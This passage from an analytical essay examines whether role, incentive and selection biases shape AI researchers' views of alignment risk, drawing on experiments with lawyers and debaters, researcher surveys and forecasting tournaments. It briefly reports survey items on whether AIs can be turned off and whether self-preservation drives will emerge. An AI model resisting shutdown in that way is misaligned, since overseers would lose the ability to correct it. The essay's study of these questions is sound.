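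The timing suggests that the bias arose while people were reading rather than when they gave their answers. If participants had only been exaggerating in their side's favor, the order would not have mattered. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, a 2019 replication by Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner, found effects about half as large. The effect on judgements of fairness fell from 1.09 to 0.65 standard deviations, and the effect on predictions fell from 0.93 to 0.39.

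A lab employee who speaks up for the company is perhaps more like a lawyer than a litigant. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned 391 law students over six semesters to act as the government's lawyer, the defendant's lawyer or a judge in a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading. Afterwards, 50% of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with 20% of the defendant's lawyers and 40% of the judges. Most of the students had received their roles only about 40 minutes earlier.

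Spamann points out that a 30-point gap is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias. A group average can shift because a minority of members shift a lot, so the result doesn't justify assuming that any particular lawyer or lab employee is biased. A gap between two sides also doesn't show which side is wrong, and perhaps only one is.

It is also unclear whether this is motivated reasoning. The students made their predictions after they had finished arguing, when they no longer had a reason to favour either side. Spamann therefore prefers the term "role-induced bias" and thinks a taste for coherence may explain it better. On that account, people who spend half an hour fitting the facts into one story come to believe it. The explanation matters for AI researchers because, if the bias comes from repeatedly telling one story, selling their shares or changing jobs will not remove it straight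 away.

### Debaters given a side by chance

People who argue about AI in public have more practice than law students and have chosen to spend their time persuading others. Competitive debaters resemble them in both respects, but competition organisers assign debaters' sides at random. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The survey covered 19 motions, including whether states should fund geoengineering aggressively instead of trying to mitigate climate change.

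The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not look anything up. Before the debate began, they filled in a survey with cash prizes for accuracy. They estimated how likely it was that certain factual claims favoring one side were true. They also estimated how likely their side was to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, which kept confidence in their own skill out of the answer. Finally, they divided some money between a neutral charity and one connected to the motion.

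After fifteen minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for a motion gave facts that favoured it a probability about 7 percentage points higher than debaters arguing against it did. The gap in confidence between the two sides was about 6 points. There was no clear effect on charitable giving before the debate, but there was a small one afterwards.

An hour of hearing the other side did not bring the debaters' views back together. After the debate the gap was 5 points on facts and 8 on confidence, and neither had changed by more than chance could explain. The debaters had listened, since at the online competitions they could list more arguments for the opposing side afterward (3.5, up from 2.8). About 80% of the gap on facts was still there the next day.

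The gap on facts was smaller among more experienced debaters (about 10 points for the less experienced and 4 for the more experienced), but experience made no difference to confidence. Raising the prize for an accurate answer from €5 to €50 had no clear effect on either. This may be because debaters saw the size of the prize only when they came to answer, after they had prepared. Kunda reports that giving people a reason to be accurate reduces bias if they get it before they see the information, but has no effect if they get it after the information and before they make a judgement.

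Some of the bias arose because the debaters thought of more arguments for their own side than for the other, almost one more on average. This imbalance accounted for about 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on confidence. Within 15 minutes, individuals had built up the kind of one-sided stock of arguments that the previous section described in communities. They knew they had been preparing one side's case but didn't correct for it enough.

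Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that these effects average 0.18 standard deviations across the three measures, about a fifth of the average in seven earlier laboratory studies. They suggest that journals may have favoured striking results, and that laboratory researchers may have picked topics with plenty of room for bias. Effects also varied widely between motions. The gap on facts was about three times the average for the motion on using private military companies against terrorism, and close to zero for several others. Nobody knows where alignment difficulty would fall in that range.

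Adjudicators gave slightly higher scores to debaters who already agreed with their assigned side, though the evidence for this is weak. If this is true, organisations that choose spokespeople for their persuasiveness will tend to choose sincere believers, so sincerity is poor evidence that a role has had no influence.

### Paid advisers and auditors

Roles at a lab come with money, but the debaters were not paid for holding a particular view. Schwardmann and colleagues summarise two experiments in which advisers could earn commissions. Chen and Gesche (2017) offered some of their 99 participants a commission for recommending a particular investment. Those participants became 17 percentage points more likely to choose the same investment for themselves, which suggests that they had come to believe their own advice. Gneezy and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment online with 900 people and varied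 when the advisers learned about the commission. Advisers who knew about it before they looked at the investments were about 34 points more likely to think the client would prefer the one that paid them. As with the lawsuits, the bias depended on people knowing their own interest before they saw the evidence.

Auditors have a conflict of interest because the company whose accounts they check usually pays them. In 2002, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which professional auditors judged several ambiguous pieces of accounting. Some imagined they had been hired by the company, and others by an outside firm that did business with it. The first group was more likely to approve the accounts, even though no real money or client was involved. An outside evaluator whom a lab pays to test its models is in a similar position.

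Making advisers declare their interests, the obvious remedy for biased advice, can make the advice more biased. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people guessed the value of the coins in a jar after getting a suggestion from an adviser who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who did not. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and ended up worse off than if they had not known. Advisers may have felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate, or they may have been trying to offset the discount they expected.

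This experiment is about reporting bias rather than belief, and its participants were strangers with no reputation to protect, unlike researchers whose colleagues will check their claims. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a sentence disclosing someone's equity in a lab is enough to make readers wary.

### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

Babcock and colleagues used the motorcycle lawsuit again to test a remedy with 98 business students in 49 pairs. Half the pairs made their predictions right after reading the case. The other half first read a short warning that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then had to list the weaknesses in theirs.

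| | No list (26 pairs) | List of weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

The remaining gap of $4,676 is small enough to be due to chance. The writing itself seems to have narrowed the gap, because telling people about the bias had no effect in earlier research by the same group. Those people expected their opponents to be biased but considered themselves immune.

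Other mild remedies have also done little. Spamann reminded half the students in two semesters that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. Among students who got their roles in class, the gap between the two sides was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, report that offering €100 for an accurate prediction did not reduce bias in another courtroom experiment.

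Stark and Milyavsky tested the list of weaknesses on 468 law students from twelve schools. It reduced the bias in their predictions about the judge but not in their views of what would be fair. If the same is true of AI, making a lab's staff list the objections to their safety plan might improve their forecasts of whether a method will work on the next model, without much changing their opinion of how much risk is acceptable.

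In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues studied practising lawyers' predictions in real cases and could not reproduce the benefit of a similar prompt. They suggested that people with more invested in an outcome might resist such a prompt more. Another possibility is that lawyers already consider the weaknesses of their cases in their work, so listing them again adds nothing. Both explanations could apply to alignment researchers, who have usually heard the main objections to their views many times.

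### Herd's case that every camp is overconfident

Herd argues that biases of this kind make AI risk theorists in every camp too sure of themselves. The effects in single experiments are modest. For example, people typically rate evidence as 8–16% better when it suits them. But someone thinking about alignment also has to frame the question, choose what to read and remember it later, and Herd thinks bias at each stage multiplies the bias from the one before. The colleagues they trust have gone through the same stages with biases of their own.

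The framing stage is the easiest to see. Carlsmith lists six premises that must all hold for a disaster to happen. Nate Soares, who is much more pessimistic, lists three conditions that must all hold for things to go well: the world must be in a fit state to use AI well, researchers must have solved technical alignment, and the organisation in charge must behave properly. Someone who gives every item on both lists a 70% probability would get a 12% chance of disaster from Carlsmith's list (0.7⁶) and 66% from Soares's (1 − 0.7³). Using only one of these frames could lead a person to a confident answer.

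Herd roughly estimates the total effect by giving each stage a factor that multiplies the odds. By this estimate, a careful scientist whose evidence supports a credence of 50% would end up at 69%. Someone who makes an unusual effort to correct for bias would end up at 58%, and a typical participant in an experiment would end up at 86%.

These figures are very uncertain, as Herd says repeatedly. The framing factor is a guess, and the social factors mostly duplicate the individual ones. Keeping only the factors for how the careful scientist selects, evaluates and remembers evidence lowers the 69% to about 56%. The conversion from ratings to odds is also doubtful. Herd treats a 12% inflation in the rated quality of evidence as multiplying the odds by 1.12, but the effect should depend on how much evidence there is. If the evidence on each side is worth 3 units of log-odds, overweighting one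 side by 12% adds 0.36, which turns 50% into 59%. If each side is worth only 0.5, the same bias gives 51.5%. An honest 50% is therefore easier to distort when it is based on a large, evenly balanced literature than when it is based on a few weak arguments.

Several commenters disagreed with Herd's conclusion. One was annoyed that people are so sure no one should be confident, since someone can sometimes understand every side's arguments and see where they go wrong, even when experts disagree. Herd accepted this but thought people claim to be in that position far more often than they are. Another objected that overconfident people need better calibration, not lower confidence for everyone. Two commenters had found from quizzes or forecasting that they were underconfident. Another suggested that a person who has already examined a hundred bad arguments against a view is right to give the next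 one less attention, so what looks like bias may be a way to save effort.

These replies weaken the advice more than the diagnosis. Herd's argument is a reason to distrust very high confidence among both optimists and pessimists, but it doesn't establish whether a particular theorist should be less confident or which side is nearer the truth.

Some earlier, more alarming claims about bias have not held up. Herd reports that experiments suggesting that knowledge and skill make people more biased did not replicate, although knowledge doesn't usually make people less biased either. The "backfire effect", in which contrary evidence strengthens a belief, is rare. However, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) falsely told people that their personalities matched a particular country's national character and put them on that country's team. Even this weak loyalty slightly affected how they judged information.

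### From an afternoon to a career

A career could bias researchers more than these experiments did, because they spend years in a role with a salary and friends attached to it, but it also gives them years to learn from mistakes, which could reduce bias. The few comparisons of short and long exposure don't show bias growing steadily. Spamann's students were about equally biased whether they had received their roles that day or five days before. Other law students, who had typically spent more than 30 hours preparing for a moot court, showed a similar bias.

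Experience also has mixed effects. It halved one of the debaters' biases and did not change the other. In *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), by contrast, only people with long experience of their assigned role were too optimistic about the outcome. The 1995 finding is probably more worrying for AI, because lawyers eventually hear the verdict and debaters the result, while nobody has yet seen whether alignment succeeds on systems far more capable than people.

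Studies of people in real jobs find that they hold beliefs that suit their roles, but cannot rule out selection. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study in which teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania held self-serving views of fairness. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research showing that financial advisers invest their own money in the underperforming funds they earn commissions for selling. The advisers evidently believed in the funds, but they may have done so before they took the job.

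These effects are smaller than some disagreements about AI. A 7-point gap near the middle of the scale, like the debaters' gap on facts, is about 0.28 in log-odds. If a role shifted credences in disaster by the same amount, and a neutral person would say 10%, people in opposing roles would say about 9% and 11%. An effect five times as large, closer to those in the laboratory studies, would give about 5% and 18%. The gap between the 5% median among AI researchers and a credence of 50% is about ten times the debaters' gap. Taking on a role once could not produce a bias that large, but repeated bias over many years might, and so might selection.

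Whether researchers saw the evidence before or after taking a job may matter more than how long they stay in it. Litigants usually know which side they are on from the moment of the accident, but many AI researchers studied the arguments about alignment before they had a job that gave them a stake in the answer. The experiments suggest that their first assessment deserves more trust than their reading of evidence that has appeared since they took the job. However, most of the evidence about highly capable models is recent, and the people who know it best already had a role when they first saw it.

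## What surveys of different groups of researchers show

Unlike the experiments on lawyers and debaters, surveys study AI researchers themselves, but those researchers were not randomly assigned to their jobs. A survey that asks each person once can therefore rarely separate the effects of selection, motivated reasoning, information gained on the job and reporting bias. It does show how much beliefs differ between groups, and sometimes that a difference predicted from incentives isn't there.

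### Two decades between neighbouring fields

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* was an early attempt to measure selection bias among AI researchers. It used a collection of predictions about when AI would reach human level, rather than beliefs about safety. The median researcher working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher in other specialties. AI researchers also gave earlier dates than people outside the field, though the samples were too small to be sure.

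"Optimistic" in that title means expecting human-level AI soon. Someone who expects this may be pessimistic about alignment, since an early arrival leaves less time to work on it.

AI Impacts treats the two-decade gap in predicted dates as the most that selection could explain. People who already expect rapid progress are more likely to take up AGI research. If wishful thinking or another cause also makes their predictions earlier, selection explains only part of the gap.

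The gap is the maximum selection bias only if nothing about the job pushes forecasts later. Suppose selection made AGI researchers' dates 30 years too early, but daily experience of the obstacles then made them ten years later. The gap would still be 20 years, but the selection bias would be 30. If AGI researchers instead had good evidence that progress would be fast, the bias could be zero. AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise is hard to rule out as an explanation and could push forecasts either way.

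The evidence was also thin, with only 41 statements made since 2000: 13 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, six from futurists and six from everyone else. Whatever the size of the bias, AGI researchers were overrepresented. They were a small part of the AI field but made almost a third of the predictions, so averaging published forecasts gave their views far more weight than their numbers justified. Published estimates of alignment difficulty probably have the same problem, because people who find the subject uninteresting rarely publish one.

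### Safety researchers and other AI researchers

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about alignment, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Forty-four replied. The first question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%. The second asked how likely it was that the same outcome would result from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, and the median was 30%. Individual answers ranged from about 1% to about 99%.

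The second question is a better measure of alignment difficulty than p(doom) because it excludes catastrophes in which a tyrant uses a perfectly obedient AI. The answers still depend on how hard people try to solve alignment and which systems they choose to deploy.

A range that wide is hard to reconcile with the simplest threshold model, in which only the most worried tenth of the population join the field. In that model the least worried member has a credence of 43%, which is higher than the actual medians. A version in which worry is only one of several reasons for joining fits better, giving an average credence of 29%. The match is partly luck, because the model's inputs were illustrative and its question was different from the surveys'. But some people in the field have a credence of 1%, so people clearly don't have to be alarmed to join.

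The median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. Bensinger's medians were higher, and the difference in log-odds is five to eight times the gap that 15 minutes of preparation created between debaters on questions of fact. Some of the difference must come from the wording. Bensinger's phrase "drastically worse than it could have been" covers many outcomes short of extinction or permanent disempowerment, so safety researchers would have given higher numbers even if they had agreed with everyone else about AI. The rest could come from selection, colleagues' influence or greater knowledge, and neither survey's data can separate these explanations.

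### People who don't reply

Another kind of selection happens after the invitations go out. About 15% of the people invited to the 2023 survey replied, and if worried researchers were keener to answer, the results exaggerate the field's worry. Roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a chance above 10%, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* The effect of uneven replies on that share is easy to work out. If s is the share among respondents, and worried people are r times as likely as others to reply, the share among everyone invited is

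s / (s + r(1 − s))

If 40% of respondents were above 10%, and worried people were three times as likely to reply as others, the true share of the field above 10% would be 18%. That is less than half the surveyed share, but still substantial given how severe a threefold bias would be. The bias might also go the other way. If worried people were a third as likely to reply, perhaps because they had tired of being asked, the true share would be 67%.

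The response rate also lets us calculate a minimum for the share of invited researchers who are worried. Of the 15% who replied, 40% were worried, so the share is at least 6% even if none of the non-respondents were worried.

The organisers offered participants $50, which gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to answer. This probably reduced selection bias, but we can't conclude from it that the remaining bias is small. A few enthusiasts giving answers near 100% can raise the survey's 16% mean much more than its 5% median.

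### Does ignorance explain low concern?

Field also ran a survey that tried to find out why researchers disagree. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages for four of the statements were:

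| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Every average in the safety column is a multiple of one seventh, so the column probably covers only seven people. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. The difference between their answers and everyone else's on the first statement is too large to be explained by chance, but it may reflect the views of that fellowship as much as those of safety researchers in general.

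The comparison between academics and industry respondents is more useful for judging the effect of commercial jobs, and it shows little sign of one. If a company salary made people dismissive of risk, industry respondents should have stood out on all four statements. They were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but with only about 14 industry respondents, chance could easily produce that difference. They were also less confident about turning AI off and less likely to call safety work a waste of time. A sample this small could miss a real effect of moderate size. It also combines engineers at frontier labs, whose equity might matter a great deal, with people at companies that only use machine learning.

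Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. Some people see AI as a controllable tool. They think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is exaggerated. Others see AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation. The first group was less familiar with AI safety terms. Of the people who knew the term "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it.

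Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. If so, sceptics' estimates deserve less weight. But familiarity and worry would also be linked if people became worried first and then read about what worried them, or if anyone who took a safety job had to learn the terms.

The correlations are weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The seven safety researchers could have produced much of this correlation. If they knew the term better than everyone else by 1.5 standard deviations, which seems modest for people in the field, that difference and the gap between the two groups' views on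 the risk statement would create a correlation of around −0.15, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other respondents.

Researchers can also have an idea without knowing the term for it. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, yet 51% agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI.

Field's survey included a small experiment in which each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, one each by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects.

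If ignorance were the main reason for low concern, one might expect a good explanation to change more minds. However, the reading took under five minutes, which is too short to give anyone a working knowledge of the literature. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so only a large shift would have been visible. The result counts against the idea that sceptics have simply never met the argument, but it doesn't show whether longer study would persuade them.

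The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, such as Markov random fields. People tend to work in fields whose premises they accept and to know the vocabulary of those fields, which is enough to explain both this pattern and sceptics' lower familiarity with safety research. Data like these therefore give little support to the claim that scepticism comes from ignorance of safety research, or to the parallel claim sceptics could make, that concern comes from ignorance of machine learning.

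### The choice of question

A much larger survey gives a different impression of what AI researchers worry about. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take part without payment, and analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey; the analysed responses come to 4.3% of those invited. They ran the survey in June and July 2024, so the answers don't reflect the past two years of progress.

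Only 3.4% of answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. The researchers who ran the survey call this a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term and speculative risks.

This finding contradicts the idea that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it doesn't conflict with the 2023 survey. A person can put a 10% chance on human extinction and still name misinformation, because misinformation is already happening. The percentages also depend on how finely the coders divided the answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Combined, these five categories make up to 12%, or less if some answers received more than one code.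 At 12%, the combined category would be near the top of the list.

O'Donovan and colleagues reasonably object that the 2023 survey came from an organisation focused on existential risk, and that asking experts for probabilities of extinction hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other concerns. But their own question does not record a respondent's second-greatest worry, and they favour a view of AI as "normal technology", which the low figure supports. Each team chose a format likely to make its own concern look prominent, perhaps without intending to. Neither question was about how hard alignment is, but in a separate question in the 2023 survey, a majority of respondents rated it harder than other problems in AI.

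The differences between sectors are more informative about incentives. Researchers in firms were more likely than those elsewhere to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Almost none of them named environmental damage as their main worry, compared with 2% of researchers at universities and research organisations. Both findings fit the suspicion that people play down harms their employer might be causing. But researchers in firms were also more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) and job losses (9% against 7%), neither of which is a convenient worry for a company selling AI. O'Donovan and colleagues don't list existential risk or alignment among the sector differences. Researchers in firms were therefore less worried about some harms but not all, and the survey can't show whether their jobs made them less worried or whether less worried people chose those jobs.

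AI researchers are more positive about AI than the general public is. In this survey, 87% said that the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% in a 2023 survey of the British public. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, which had a response rate of 8%. The scientists were more likely than the public to be positive (20.6% against 4.4%), but the largest group of scientists, at 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits. The Pew Research Center's surveys of American adults and AI experts found a similar contrast, which the podcast host Robert Wiblin called "night and day" in his summary of a conversation with Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science research.

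Selection on entry probably explains at least some of this, since few people would spend a career building something they thought harmful. But Pew also found that both the experts and the public wanted more regulation, so people who are optimistic about AI's benefits can still worry about its risks.

### Inside Anthropic

The surveys so far provide little evidence about people at frontier labs, who have the most at stake personally and the best information. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) provides some by comparing Anthropic's staff with American adults. The researchers work for or with Anthropic and published the results on its website.

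| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

A detailed Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the method. In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. Anthropic polled its own staff, and 1,334 people from all departments replied. The adults could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question, but the analysis excluded those answers. If the Nobel question was typical, its 39% corresponds to between 31% and 34% of all the adults asked. The staff had no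 "don't know" option, though they could skip a question.

The 91% figure can't show whether lab employees are biased about alignment, because the survey measures what people expect AI to be able to do, not how hard they think it will be to align. A person who expects very capable systems by 2030 may think that alignment is now extremely difficult because so little time remains, or that it will be easier than it looks because AI will do much of the research. O'Donovan and colleagues' results suggest that the same expectation can lead to both alarm and enthusiasm. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and also more likely to want AI developed as fast as possible.

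Sacher and colleagues compared a lab's staff with people outside it, and think their expectations differ because the staff have had a different experience of AI. The two groups broadly agreed about what AI can already do. In both, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was similarly strong. So the staff seem to start from different expectations about AI, but to reason from them about the labour market much as other people do.

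This is good evidence about how the two groups reason, but it doesn't show where the staff's expectations came from. If Anthropic had hired people who already expected rapid progress, the link between their own work and unemployment would look the same. The figures on time saved suggest that the expectations came from experience, since staff report larger savings now and could reasonably extrapolate from them. But people who expect a lot from AI may also try harder to find uses for it, or judge the time saved more generously. Staff might also answer favourably out of loyalty, since their employer was polling them about its own product.

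Anthropic also screens for attitudes. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that every candidate has a culture interview that includes a question about putting the company's mission ahead of its future share price. Someone who thought AI would never matter much would presumably struggle to answer convincingly.

The company could separate selection from experience by following the same employees over time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) did this in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, published on the same day, and found that employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This method removes the effect of who joined, because each person is compared with their earlier self. However, the study's main findings track output this way, not beliefs. Repeating the expectations survey with new recruits in their first week, and again a year later, would show how much the job changes their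 minds. It would still not show whether the change came from better information or from having equity, since employees acquire both at about the same time.

When Morning Consult asked the Nobel question again in September, with a new sample of 7,613 adults, the share saying yes had risen from 39% to 44%. If that reflects a real change and not just a different sample, the public's expectations moved about a tenth of the way across the gap in a month because of news available to everybody, not because of working at a lab.

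AI experts are a closer comparison group than the general public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all of its panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Knowing a lot about AI evidently doesn't lead most people to expect what lab leaders expect. Disagreement among the experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. A lab that recruited mainly from the experts with the highest expectations could therefore have staff with unusual views before the job had changed anyone's mind.

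### Philosophers of religion

In philosophy, too, specialists can disagree sharply with their colleagues about a question whose answer nobody can look up. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 73% of those who specialised in philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, the belief that a god exists, compared with about 15% of all the philosophers surveyed.

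Philosophers of religion may be more likely than other philosophers to be theists because they know the arguments best, in which case everyone else should move towards their view, or because religious people are more likely to take up the subject. The philosopher Helen De Cruz asked specialists what they had believed before and after they entered the field. Most of the theists had already been believers when they entered. Among the specialists who had changed their minds, more had moved away from theism than towards it.

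If those recollections are accurate, selection on entry explains the high proportion of theists, and studying the subject slightly reduced it. The proportion of theists and the direction of change then support opposite conclusions about the strength of the arguments. De Cruz's evidence shows that the 73% is poor evidence for theism, though it doesn't refute theism, and a survey of current beliefs alone could not have established this. Selection on exit might matter too, since philosophers who lose their faith may also lose interest in the subject and drop out of the sample. The survey would then understate how often study leads people away from belief.

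The case also gives a sense of how strong selection can get. If nobody ever changed their mind, theists would have to be about 15 times as likely as other philosophers to choose this specialty. For selection alone to turn the American public's 39% into Anthropic's 91%, people who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 would have to be about 16 times as likely as other people to end up at the company. Something close to this seems to have happened in the philosophers' specialty, which offers no share options, so the ratio is less implausible than it sounds. The selection required at Anthropic would also be weaker than that, because the company recruits mainly from people with technical training, who probably already expected more from AI than the average adult.

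None of the AI surveys reports what its respondents believed before they took their present jobs. Future surveys could easily put De Cruz's question to safety researchers, capabilities researchers and campaigners. The answers would rely on memory, however, and a person whose credence in disaster has risen from 10% to 50% may sincerely recall having always been worried. That error would make selection look stronger than it was and hide any effect the job had on the person's beliefs.

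## What happens when outsiders are asked to study the arguments

Researchers can get around the limits of surveys by recruiting people for reasons unrelated to AI risk and taking them through the whole case for worrying about it. If safety researchers are worried mainly because worried people choose the field, most people recruited this way should stay unconvinced. Superforecasters are good candidates because they earned their reputations on short-term questions, mostly about world politics. Ordinary AI researchers are another option, since few chose their work because of their views on extinction.

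### Prizes for changing minds

The largest test was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity made forecasts, gave their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Forecasts about extinction by 2100 can't be checked soon enough to reward accuracy, so the institute tried paying bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

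*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Few people had changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The superforecasters mostly kept their views, as the selection explanation predicts. But the experts were not noticeably less worried after four months among capable people who rejected their case.

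Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their existing views, especially on distant questions where they wouldn't soon be proved wrong. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Anyone who expects the danger to come from systems not yet built would do the same, even without bias. The worried participants also overestimated how worried other people would be. This is harder to explain by their expectations about future systems, and it suggests that they mostly talked to people who agreed with them. One worried participant, Peter McCluskey, admitted that he had spent so long on LessWrong that he was unprepared to argue with intelligent people who thought recent AI progress was mostly hype.

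Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of every risk. This may be only weak evidence for low estimates, because the pattern could partly reflect how common those estimates were. If most participants gave low estimates, and people generally assume that others think as they do, those with low estimates would make the best predictions.

The format may also have made persuasion harder. Participants complained afterwards that they had to argue in comment threads with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and that replies could take over a week. One participant said they had forgotten what they had been thinking by the time a reply came.

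The experts were also not a neutral sample of their professions. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that has long treated AI as a major risk. One commenter said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and guessed that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

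Very low probabilities are also hard to elicit. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction as odds instead of percentages, their answers were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, but nobody had tested this, so it would be unwise to read much into the difference between 0.38% and, say, 0.1%.

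### Eight weeks of argument

The blogger Scott Alexander objected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months was too little time to discuss them alongside dozens of other questions. The institute had already run a smaller study that partly addresses this objection. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended most of the concerned group. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century might be decisive, and most of the sceptics also questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views.

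The sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants spent 31. The two groups' estimates of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 changed as follows.

| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only about 8% in log-odds. The two sides persuaded each other even less than that suggests. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had started taking AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs, excluding one who had made a typing error.

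Sceptics who did 80 hours of work had not simply dropped out at step two of the argument, as people do in Trammell's model. But they weren't typical outsiders, because the organisers chose them partly for having put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. This excluded any superforecaster whom the tournament had already persuaded. The sceptics also knew which camp they belonged to, and the experiments on debaters suggest that a label can affect how people weigh evidence even when it is assigned by chance.

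Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the claim that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The concerned group had begun its own summary with this claim. The omission was serious because the claim is much the same as Soares's list of conditions for a good outcome, which leads to far higher risk estimates than Carlsmith's list.

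Small shifts are normal in studies of this kind. Only about 34% of researchers looking back on their adversarial collaborations on other subjects clearly reported changing their beliefs, according to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*.

### What they still disagreed about

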